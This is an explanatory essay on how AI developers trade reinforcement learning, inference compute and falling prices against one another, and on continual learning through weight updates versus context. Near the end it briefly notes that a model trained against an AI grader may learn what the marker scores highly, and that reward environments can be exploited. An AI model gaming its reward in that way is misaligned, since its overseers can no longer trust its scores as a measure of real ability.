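Developers can also use computation for reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns from these two uses of computation. It draws on charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and with o3 in April 2025. The charts show scores on versions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

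| What increased | Increase in compute | Score before and after (%) | Points per tenfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning by o1 | 100-fold | 20 to 80 | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning of o1 | 100-fold | 33 to 66 | 16.5 |
| Reinforcement learning of o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26 to 88 | 15.5 |

A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute gained about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute therefore takes about a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is four tenfold steps instead of two. The readings in the table give somewhat lower figures, about 4,300-fold for o1 alone and 7,400-fold for the longer series, but nobody can read these charts that precisely.

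Ord also compared whole models, assuming that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1. By his rule, that should be worth about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens, and OpenAI's chart shows o3 reaching the same scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, which would fit another tenfold increase, although OpenAI hadn't said how much training the model used.

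Developers could at first scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to total training compute, because they started with so little of it. Suppose pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning uses 0.01. Making reinforcement learning ten times larger raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1, an increase of about 9 per cent. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 2, and the one after that to 11. A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so its next tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

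Ord concluded that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to scale much further, leaving longer reasoning as the main way to turn more computation into better results. In his original October 2025 post, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability from a further tenfold increase. His November paper softens the forecast slightly, allowing for one or two jumps from a further 10- or 100-fold increase.

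His most dramatic figure depends on more assumptions. He starts from estimates that a 100-fold increase in pretraining, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. He then converts that into a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, this would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. An error in either conversion would change the result greatly, because he multiplies one by the other.

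### Objections to the comparison

One of several objections from readers of Ord's original post was that reinforcement learning also raises the level of performance at which longer reasoning stops helping. They argued that GPT-4 would not catch up with GPT-5 however long it reasoned, so the exchange rate has no meaning beyond GPT-4's limit. Ord replied that most of the benefit of this training comes from letting a model use longer chains productively. In his comparison of two Claude models from before and after this training was introduced, the chains became about 30 times longer. Those extra tokens make each answer more expensive.

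Another reader pointed out that Ord's explanation doesn't account for the curve's slope. Ord had linked the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt, since it gets a single score after writing thousands of tokens. But if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same thing, the curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart and keep the same slope.

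Ord agreed, and he and the reader worked out a better explanation. During the training of DeepSeek's R1, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If attempts lengthen in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, but developers could partly avoid the problem by limiting the length of attempts.

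In February 2026 Epoch AI, whose data Ord had used for some of his charts, replied with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* Epoch AI accepts that reasoning for longer is often the more efficient choice for a problem the model can already solve. But it is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure, because the figure comes from a few points on charts whose original axes had no numbers. It also cites a study in which one reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of another on comparable benchmarks. The study used far less compute than o1 or o3, but doubling the slope would be enough to remove the difference that Ord measured.

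The curves cover models from 2024 and 2025. A proper test on 2026 models would require knowing how much reinforcement learning each one received, which companies mostly keep confidential, so later releases allow only a rough check. To score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, another set of hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Under Ord's rule, reinforcement learning must increase by the square of the saving in tokens, so this 8.6-fold saving would have required about 74 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI may have increased it that much in eight months, but better training methods or a better pretrained model would explain the result just as well.

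The Erdős results from September 2026 also fit the first reader's objection. With at least $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none and GPT-6 Astra solved two. With new weights, the same budget was enough to solve more problems, though the scores don't show whether reinforcement learning was responsible.

### Four separate limits

Five tenfold increases in inference compute turn a $1 query into a $100,000 query. Whether such increases are possible depends on what users will pay, how long they can wait, how many chips and how much electricity are available, and how much text a model can use at once. Any of these limits could stop the growth first.

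For ordinary users, the first limit is money. In the discussion of his post, Ord estimated that many people pay about $1 a day for AI and that $10 a day was near the upper limit for most of them. That leaves room for one tenfold increase in spending. A commenter replied that longer reasoning lets models do longer and more valuable tasks, for which people will pay more. This is plausible for companies, and $10,000 may be a fair price for an important theorem. Some customers already spend much more than others, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per puzzle with o3.

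Waiting time limits a single chain or agent even with an unlimited budget. In the Erdős attempts, GPT-6 Astra typically cost about $15 an hour, and its disproof of problem 1 took 84 hours and cost $1,384. At $15 an hour, a single $100,000 attempt would take about nine months. Splitting that money across 100 simultaneous attempts would take less than three days, but the user would get more tries instead of deeper reasoning, and would need a way to recognise a successful one.

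The supply of chips limits total inference compute. Ord points out in the governance report that if each query uses 100 times as much compute, the same chips can serve only 1 per cent as many queries. Companies are buying more chips very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, and its spending is growing fourfold annually. At that rate, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in three years. Some of the new capacity goes to training and to new customers, so compute per query has to grow more slowly than the total unless demand stalls.

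Electricity is part of the same limit. Running ten times as many chips takes roughly ten times the power, unless newer chips do more with each watt. Data centres and power stations also take time to build, so spending more money isn't enough to raise the limit quickly.

The context window also limits longer reasoning. A chain of 10,000 tokens can grow tenfold only twice before it fills a million-token window. Long before then, the compute needed for attention grows faster than the length of the chain, and the model may start to overlook or misuse earlier parts of its work. Once the window is full, the model has to continue from summaries or divide the task among several agents. This may well be enough for some long tasks, since by the higher estimates the average result in OpenAI's October release took more tokens than one such window holds.

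### How fast the price falls

Epoch AI's main reply to Ord was that the cost burden may not last, because the price of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Developers train smaller models on the output of larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, write more efficient software and buy better chips. In the FrontierMath example, GPT-5.2 cost more per token than o4-mini but needed far fewer tokens, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to a fivefold fall in a year. Epoch AI put the general trend very roughly at 5- to 10-fold a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

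Gundlach and colleagues had found the same range in a larger dataset. For April 2024 to November 2025, they calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token any provider charged. They then estimated how that cost changed over time for models with the same score. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and repairs to real software.

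For models with the best combination of price and score, the price fell 5- to 10-fold a year. It fell more slowly among all models, and the rate varied widely with performance. On the science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The software estimate is based on just 19 models.

If spending stays constant, each tenfold step requires a tenfold fall in price. When the price falls f-fold per year, a step takes 1/log₁₀(f) years, which is one year for a 10-fold annual fall and 1.4 years for a 5-fold fall. Five steps would then take about five to seven years.

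More recently, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimated in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen even faster since 2023, by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. They used five benchmarks and took the cheapest model that could reach each score, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. An OpenAI reasoning model of January 2025 answered science questions at about $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 per question.

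Prices fall more slowly as a capability ages. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the price of a level of performance falls about 66 per cent a quarter when it is new and 32 per cent a quarter after two years, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive. If so, part of the early fall comes from lower profits, not from extra computing power.

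All these studies measure performance on benchmarks, which developers may train their models to do well on. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to be more brittle, and that a model can probably shrink only so far before it loses general ability. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the price per token fell 9- to 900-fold a year, but Epoch AI's later reply to Ord doesn't rely on these figures, partly because they ignore the extra tokens that reasoning models use.

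Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower fall. Using 21,024 posted prices and a scale of ability based on 64 benchmarks, Zhu estimates that the price per token for models of equal ability fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a plausible range of 10 to 59 per cent. From January to July 2026, the price didn't fall at all. Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, whereas the other studies follow a customer who always switches to the cheapest model.

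The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also estimated how the price per completed task had changed, which would be the most useful measure here because it includes the number of tokens a model needs. Zhu withdrew the result in November because the data don't show whether the price rose or fell. The estimates for three periods were a rise, a larger rise and a fall, each with a margin of error that included zero change. Zhu had only one measurement of tokens per task for each model, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's estimate, so they can't confirm or refute that estimate.

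The table shows how long a tenfold step takes at each of these rates if spending stays constant. The row for chips uses Epoch AI's estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49 per cent a year since 2023.

| Measure | Yearly change | Years for one tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a fixed score, Emberson and Roodman | 13-fold fall | 0.9 |
| Price of a fixed score, Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold fall | 1 to 1.4 |
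| The part due to better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues | 3-fold fall | 2.1 |
| Price per token at equal ability, Zhu | 40 per cent fall | 4.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar, Epoch AI | 49 per cent rise | 5.8 |
| Price per token of the same model, Zhu | 7 per cent fall | 33 |

The last row matters most for a model with fixed weights. Zhu found that companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell, and that all of the improvement came from new models that were more capable at a similar price. List prices may not reflect falling costs or private discounts. Even so, the rapid fall in prices that Epoch AI describes, which lets customers keep buying more reasoning for the same money, depends heavily on developers training new models.

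The newest capabilities are getting more expensive to use even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on these benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Comparing scores at equal cost roughly halved the measured rate of progress on the science questions. Ord and Epoch AI can therefore both be right, because the cost of getting the best available answer is rising while the cost of matching last year's best falls sharply.

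### Paying once or paying every time

The cost of reasoning comes back with every query, while a developer pays for a round of training once. Suppose a model can reach the same quality in two ways. It can reason at length for a dollars a query, or answer briefly for b dollars after training that costs F. After n queries, the first way has cost a × n and the second F + b × n. They are equal when

n = F / (a − b)

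so the break-even number of queries is the training cost divided by the saving per query.

Suppose the building society's assistant spends $0.20 per question rereading the new savings account's terms and working out how they combine. After fine-tuning, it could answer just as well for $0.02, saving $0.18 per question. Collecting examples, training on them and testing the result costs $9,000, so fine-tuning breaks even at n = 50,000 questions. At 200 questions a day, that takes 250 days.

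That is a long time for an account's terms to stay the same. If the society changes them after six months, it has saved only about $6,600 and has to train the model again. If it kept notes in the context instead, it would only have to edit the document.

Falling prices also favour waiting. If prices stayed the same, fine-tuning would save the society $13,140 a year. If both prices fall steadily by a factor of f each year, the total saving never exceeds $13,140 / ln(f), however long the society keeps using the model. The limit is about $8,200 for a 5-fold fall and about $5,700 for a 10-fold fall, so neither covers the $9,000 training cost. With a 10-fold yearly fall, the society would need more than 315 questions a day to recover that cost. These calculations favour fine-tuning, because they assume that the fine-tuned model gets cheaper as quickly as the rest of the market. In practice, the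 society would probably have to move to a newer model to get the lower price, and then pay for training again.

The costs are very different for a developer with millions of customers. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and serving the model would cost $150 million over its lifetime. In Ord's example, raising spending on reinforcement learning from 1 to 10 per cent of the pretraining cost adds $9 million and lets the model reach the same scores with a third of the tokens, which saves $100 million in serving costs. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase adds $900 million. Another threefold reduction in tokens would recover that amount only if serving the model would otherwise cost more than $1.35 billion.

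## What updating the weights adds

The break-even calculation for the building society assumed that a fine-tuned model and one that rereads its documents would answer equally well. If training on the same experience gives better answers, context is only a partial substitute for it, however cheap context becomes. Researchers can move what a model has read into its weights in several ways, and in 2026 two groups compared weight updates directly with better prompts and notes.

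### Training a model to work without its notes

Suppose the assistant writes good newsletters whenever Monday's corrections are in its context. Self-distillation trains it to write the same newsletters without them. One copy of the model, the teacher, gets the request and the corrections, while another copy, the student, gets only the request. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions for each token of the answer closer to the teacher's.

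Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, write the quantity to minimise as

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ′) )

where c is the context, x the request, y the answer, θ the original weights and θ′ the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It takes the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's for each possible output, and averages these using the teacher's probabilities.

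Suppose the teacher gives "members" a probability of 0.9 and "customers" 0.1, while the student starts at 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. After training moves the student to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence falls to about 0.01. A corrected newsletter shows only which word came next, but the teacher supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so each example contains more information.

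A student trained on one request might learn only to reproduce a single paragraph. Developers therefore use a language model to write many different questions about the context, then train the student on the teacher's answers to all of them. Nobody has to collect hundreds of examples by hand, but someone still has to check the result.

The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher writes "members" in the paragraph on currency exchange, where "customers" is right, the student will learn to do the same. One round of self-distillation can remove the need to reread the notes, but it gives the student no evidence beyond what the teacher had.

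### Updating the weights while reading

Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. The model reads part of a document, predicts its tokens, and adjusts some of its weights to reduce the error before reading the next part. The document's own tokens are the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data. One version, In-place TTT, changes weights in a few layers and undoes the changes before the next input. Used this way, it is closer to temporary memory than to continual learning in the weights.

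Small updates to ordinary weights may do little good, so developers can first train a model to benefit from such updates. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes one such method, end-to-end test-time training, as "meta-learned fine-tuning". During development, a training program lets the model update itself on a text, measures how well it then predicts, and adjusts the starting weights so that later updates work better.

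Doc-to-LoRA avoids training on each new document. Charakorn and colleagues, at the Japanese company Sakana AI, trained a second network to read a document and output a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights). It works in three steps:

1. The frozen model reads the document, and the second network takes the activations from each layer.
2. For each layer it adapts, the second network outputs two thin matrices, A and B. Their product, multiplied by a scaling factor, is the change to that layer's weights.
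3. The software adds these changes to the model and removes the document from the context.

With a rank of 8, A and B need only 16,000 numbers to change a matrix of a million numbers. The second network learns by self-distillation across many documents, so the compute-heavy training happens once. For a long document, it makes an adapter for each chunk of text and stacks the adapters. Five chunks at rank 8 give a combined rank of 40, so storage still grows with the amount of text.

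Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in long stretches of distracting text and asked Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to recall it. The model can read only about 8,000 tokens at once, but with the generated adapter it answered almost perfectly for texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The second network had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. For a text of 128,000 tokens, keeping it all in context took more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory, while the adapter took under 50 megabytes.

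A four-digit number contains only about 13 bits of information, so this test mostly measures whether the network can find the right sentence. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the adapted model reached 82.5 per cent of the score it got with the passage in its context. That is impressive for an update that takes less than a second, but an assistant that lost a sixth of its accuracy on the savings account's terms would be a poor replacement for one that reread them.

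### Eight methods in a changing world

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compares weight updates with prompts and compressed contexts as conditions change. It distinguishes change across space, where the model meets new kinds of task, from change over time, where the task stays the same but the world changes. Over time, individual facts may change, a trend may shift gradually, or the model's own actions may alter its surroundings.

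The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-weight model from Alibaba, with its reasoning switched off. The researchers ran eight methods through the same stages and tested each on the current, earlier and later stages.

| Method | What it changes | How it learns |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | The prompt | A language model reads attempts and proposes edits, and the program keeps those that score well |
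| ACE | A playbook of lessons | A language model adds and removes entries |
| SFT | All weights | Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers |
| SDFT | All weights | Self-distillation, with the previous stage's model as teacher |
| GRPO | All weights | Reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at each question |
| SDPO | All weights | Training on the model's own better and worse answers |
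| Cartridges | A small block of keys and values | Self-distillation from generated questions about the text |
| In-place TTT | Weights in some layers | Test-time training |

The SDFT here uses the previous model as the teacher, which pulls the student back towards its old predictions. In the original method, the teacher instead has worked examples in its context.

The test of new tasks covered calling software tools, then questions about company finances, then biology, with 500 training examples for each. GEPA improved finance performance by almost 40 per cent during the finance stage, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE's performance rose and fell in the same way. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the untrained model's score on all three tasks. Cartridges and In-place TTT stayed flat or got worse.

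The prompt-based scores fell partly because of how the test was designed. Each method carried one prompt or playbook forward and rewrote it for the new task, but an operator could save the finance prompt and load it for the next finance question. The tasks also required different answer formats, and any answer in the wrong format scored zero. So the results show that repeatedly rewriting one prompt is a poor way to retain several tasks, but not that context can't support them.

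To test how methods handle changing facts, the researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. They trained on entries that had changed, such as a city's list of twin towns, and also tested 50 facts that had stayed the same. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, at 0.18 in the first period and 0.24 in the third, where 1 is perfect. Over the same time, its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26, and SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts without doing worse on the unchanged ones.

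These differences are small for tests of 50 questions. A fall from 0.32 to 0.26 is three questions, and GRPO's average gain is less than one. GEPA may also have had an advantage over the other methods, because it chose its edits using a validation set that contained changed facts. The paper counts the 50 changed facts used for testing separately from the 500 used for training. If the two sets don't overlap, learning the training facts perfectly would not have supplied the test answers.

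The results differed on a cleaner version of the test, in which the researchers removed edits that only altered wording or formatting and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the model the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 in the last period, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. The paper concludes that distillation struggles to replace old facts and counts SDPO as distillation, but this result supports that conclusion only for SDFT.

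Reinforcement learning, using GRPO, did badly on the gradual trend. The task was to read a company's annual report and predict whether its shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Training used one year's reports at a time, from 2015 to 2020. Even a rule that predicts 55 per cent of price moves correctly gets the wrong reward on the other 45 per cent. GRPO's accuracy dropped on both past and future years, and the prompt-based methods also failed on future years.

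SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62 per cent by the end, which is this test's best evidence that the model learned something lasting. But by then 2020 was the only future year left. The model got 31 of 50 test reports right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time. A model that usually answered "up" would also do well in any year when most shares rose.

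The last test required the model to use the results of its own actions, such as by creating a Gmail label, renaming it and then applying it to an email. On chains of three steps, an ACE playbook raised the success rate of a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-weight model from zero to 40.0 per cent. The two figures don't show which method is better, because the smaller model learned from a stronger model's successful attempts instead of its own experience. Both methods helped at every length, but success rates were still close to zero on chains of ten steps.

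A longer context window didn't help on the Gmail chains. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can read a million tokens, completed 7 per cent of the three-step chains without training, while DeepSeek V3.2, which can read 128,000, completed 30 per cent. The models differ in other ways too, but the smaller window was evidently not the main obstacle.

The researchers conclude that prompt-based methods alone are not enough for most kinds of change. Their evidence supports this well for a small model that relies on one evolving prompt. They did not test a system that keeps separate notes for each job, or a leading model with its full history in context.

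### Training the prompt and weights together

In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) combine two of these methods. They treat the prompt as a fast memory that can change immediately, and the weights as a slow one. In the version for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, they write that context "cannot by itself typically match" the gains from training.

One method alternates between GEPA, which edits the prompt, and reinforcement learning, which updates the model's weights. GEPA tries different edits and keeps four or eight prompts that work well on different questions. The model then makes several attempts at each training question, divided equally among the prompts, and reinforcement learning makes the better attempts more likely. After six weight updates, GEPA revises the prompts for the changed model.

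Most of the experiments used Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned on. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two tasks. In CodeIO, the model has to give the output of a program, and in HoVer-hard it has to write a search query to find the Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim.

| System | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| Original model with an optimised prompt | 30.2 | 10.1 |
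| Reinforcement learning alone | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| Prompt optimised once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5 | 19.3 |
| Prompt and weights trained together | 43.7 | 22.9 |

The prompt alone achieved about two fifths of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Starting reinforcement learning with a good prompt made no lasting difference, because the weights eventually learned the same things. The combined method added another two or three points, and it matched the best score from reinforcement learning alone in a third as many steps. On CodeIO each step took twice as long, so the combined method saved about a third of the time.

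This supports the claim that context alone usually falls short, but the experiment compared training with a short summary of experience, not a full record. GEPA's prompts were lists of instructions, such as a warning not to invent numbers. By step 1,100, reinforcement learning on CodeIO had used about 280,000 attempts, which at 1,000 tokens each would fill a million-token window 280 times. A summary may be the only practical way to put that much experience in context.

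The jointly trained model also came to depend on its prompt. In a separate CodeIO evaluation, it scored 43.1 per cent with the prompt but only 25.1 per cent without it, so losing the prompt would mean losing most of the benefit of the training. The model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1 per cent without an optimised prompt. On mathematics, however, almost all of the improvement came from updating the weights, which raised the score from 20.0 to 47.2 per cent.

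Tiwari and colleagues also found that, at the same score, the combined method kept the model's predictions up to 70 per cent closer to the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Smaller changes should leave more of the model's other abilities intact and may help it learn the next task.

To test this, they trained a model on HoVer, then CodeIO, then physics, with 200 steps for each. Every method kept a score of 44 to 46 per cent on HoVer, so forgetting was not the problem. But reinforcement learning alone hardly learned CodeIO, reaching 20.4 per cent, while the combined method reached 40.6. Neither mixing in old examples nor penalising large changes to the model helped. Optimising the prompt once at the start of each task raised the score to 34.2 per cent, so most of the improvement came from having a prompt suited to the new task.

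Task order also mattered. When HoVer came last, reinforcement learning alone scored 49.0 per cent on it, compared with 45.6 per cent for the combined method, although the combined method still had the higher average over the three tasks.

A puzzle shows how a prompt can help the weights start learning. The model had to find a path through a network with 25 branches, only one of which led to the goal. GRPO scores attempt i by comparing its reward with the others in its group:

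advantage = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation

If every attempt fails, every reward and every advantage is zero, so the rewards provide no signal for updating the weights. Before training, the model failed all 50 test puzzles with 16 attempts at each, and reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. The combined method began to make progress around step 50, because written feedback about where a path went wrong led to better prompts, which produced the first few successes.

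GPT-5.2, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, proposed the edits to the prompts, while reinforcement learning alone had no help from a stronger model. This can't explain the whole advantage, since GPT-5.2 also helped write the prompts that Tiwari and colleagues optimised once and then froze. But there is no much stronger model to propose edits for a leading model, so the method may help less there.

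### When context generalises better

In-context learning can also outperform updating the weights. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same new facts either as fine-tuning data or in its context, then asked it questions that required rearranging those facts.

One test used 3,600 sentences about fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model then had to choose the director's name from four options, given only the description. With all the sentences in its context, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning on them, it was almost always wrong, although random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

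The model did worse than guessing because the names of other celebrities sometimes came after a description in the training data. It had learned to produce those names in that position, and it kept choosing them whatever the description was.

The training objective helps to explain the failure. Fine-tuning on a sentence that starts with the name raises

p(description | name)

but the question depends on

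p(name | description)

Training does not directly raise the second probability, and the weights that produce a film title from a name need not produce the name from the title. When the original sentence is in context, the network can draw on the name as it processes the description that follows. Attention from a later question about the film can then match that description and retrieve the name with it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test the mechanism because it measured only the answers.

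In-context learning also did better than fine-tuning on simple logic with invented words. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to infer that all troff are yomp. The advantage of in-context learning was smaller on a larger set of 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right there, perhaps because other facts in the articles pointed to the same answer. Neither method did well on categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

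Lampinen and colleagues' results fit with the study of invented grammars, where fine-tuning usually beat in-context learning. In the grammar study, the test strings had the same form as the training strings, and the model needed to learn one pattern very well. Lampinen and colleagues' tests required the model to use a fact in a form it had never seen. For the building society, fine-tuning may be better for keeping a consistent house style, and in-context learning for answering an unexpected question about how two clauses combine.

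Lampinen and colleagues largely repaired the weakness of fine-tuning. They put the documents in a model's context, had it write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set often did better than keeping the original documents in context. The weights could store the reversed facts once the training data included them, and the model generated those data through in-context learning.

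### Dividing the work

These results favour using both context and weight updates. Dorovatas and colleagues propose using context and an external memory for fast adaptation, and occasional training to move lasting lessons into the weights. They borrow the idea from a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus records new episodes quickly and the cortex slowly absorbs general knowledge from them.

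Dorovatas and colleagues propose a design in which a working memory holds what the model needs for the current task, and a long-term memory stores facts and past episodes. Between tasks, the system replays those episodes, trains the core model on what they have in common, and then compresses or deletes some of them. The training should be infrequent and aims to improve general skills rather than memorise each event. The design is a research programme and still needs to be tested in a working system.

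The building society's assistant would write Monday's correction into a note straight away. If the correction still held after six months and applied to every newsletter, it might be worth training into an adapter. This month's interest rate would stay in a document, because it will soon change and the assistant must quote it exactly. The assistant could also keep the source of each trained lesson, so that someone could correct the lesson and retrain the adapter.

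Context may also make training safer. In the 2026 conference talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan presented tests of the idea that a model needs less widespread changes to its weights if it can infer the current task from its context. If the context makes clear that a text is the society's newsletter, training can link "members" to that setting. Without that information, training may raise the probability of "members" everywhere.

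Lampinen (2026) thinks that notes, retrieval and distillation might together be enough for effective continual learning, and that cost and technical difficulty often stop developers from combining them. But he also thinks it possible that something more basic has to change. A model can't fit unlimited notes in its context, and a developer can't distil every conversation. The brain's systems overlap across timescales from milliseconds to decades, with no sharp boundary between learning in the moment and learning for life. An AI system may need similar overlap for one lesson to build on another.

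### Longer sequences and weaker signals

These experiments all cover far less than months of work. The comparison of eight methods used three new tasks, three periods of changing facts and six years of company reports. Tiwari and colleagues' longest sequence had six tasks, such as counting letters and rotating a grid of numbers, with 100 training steps each. Both methods learned all six, and the combined one finished 4.5 points higher on average. A small loss at each stage would be hard to detect over six tasks. If each update removed 1 per cent of what remained of an old skill, 94 per cent would be left after six updates, but only 37 per cent after 100.

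The models were also small or old. Tiwari and colleagues repeated one experiment with a 32-billion-weight model and found a similar advantage of about 2.4 points for the combined method. This is encouraging, but that model is still far smaller than the leading models. Larger models may forget less when they train, which could favor updating the weights, but they may also learn more from their context, which could favor in-context learning.

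Most of the successful training relied on questions with known answers. Tiwari and colleagues also tried open-ended medical questions, where another language model marked each answer against a list of criteria. After 500 steps, one model scored 77.9 per cent with the combined method and 74.6 with reinforcement learning alone. But the same kind of marking supplied both the training reward and the test score, so some of the improvement may have come from learning which answers the marker scores highly.

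Office work often provides even less than that. The editor's corrections are few and sometimes wrong, and a rise in newsletter readership could have many causes. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that developers lack open-ended environments whose rewards a model can't exploit.
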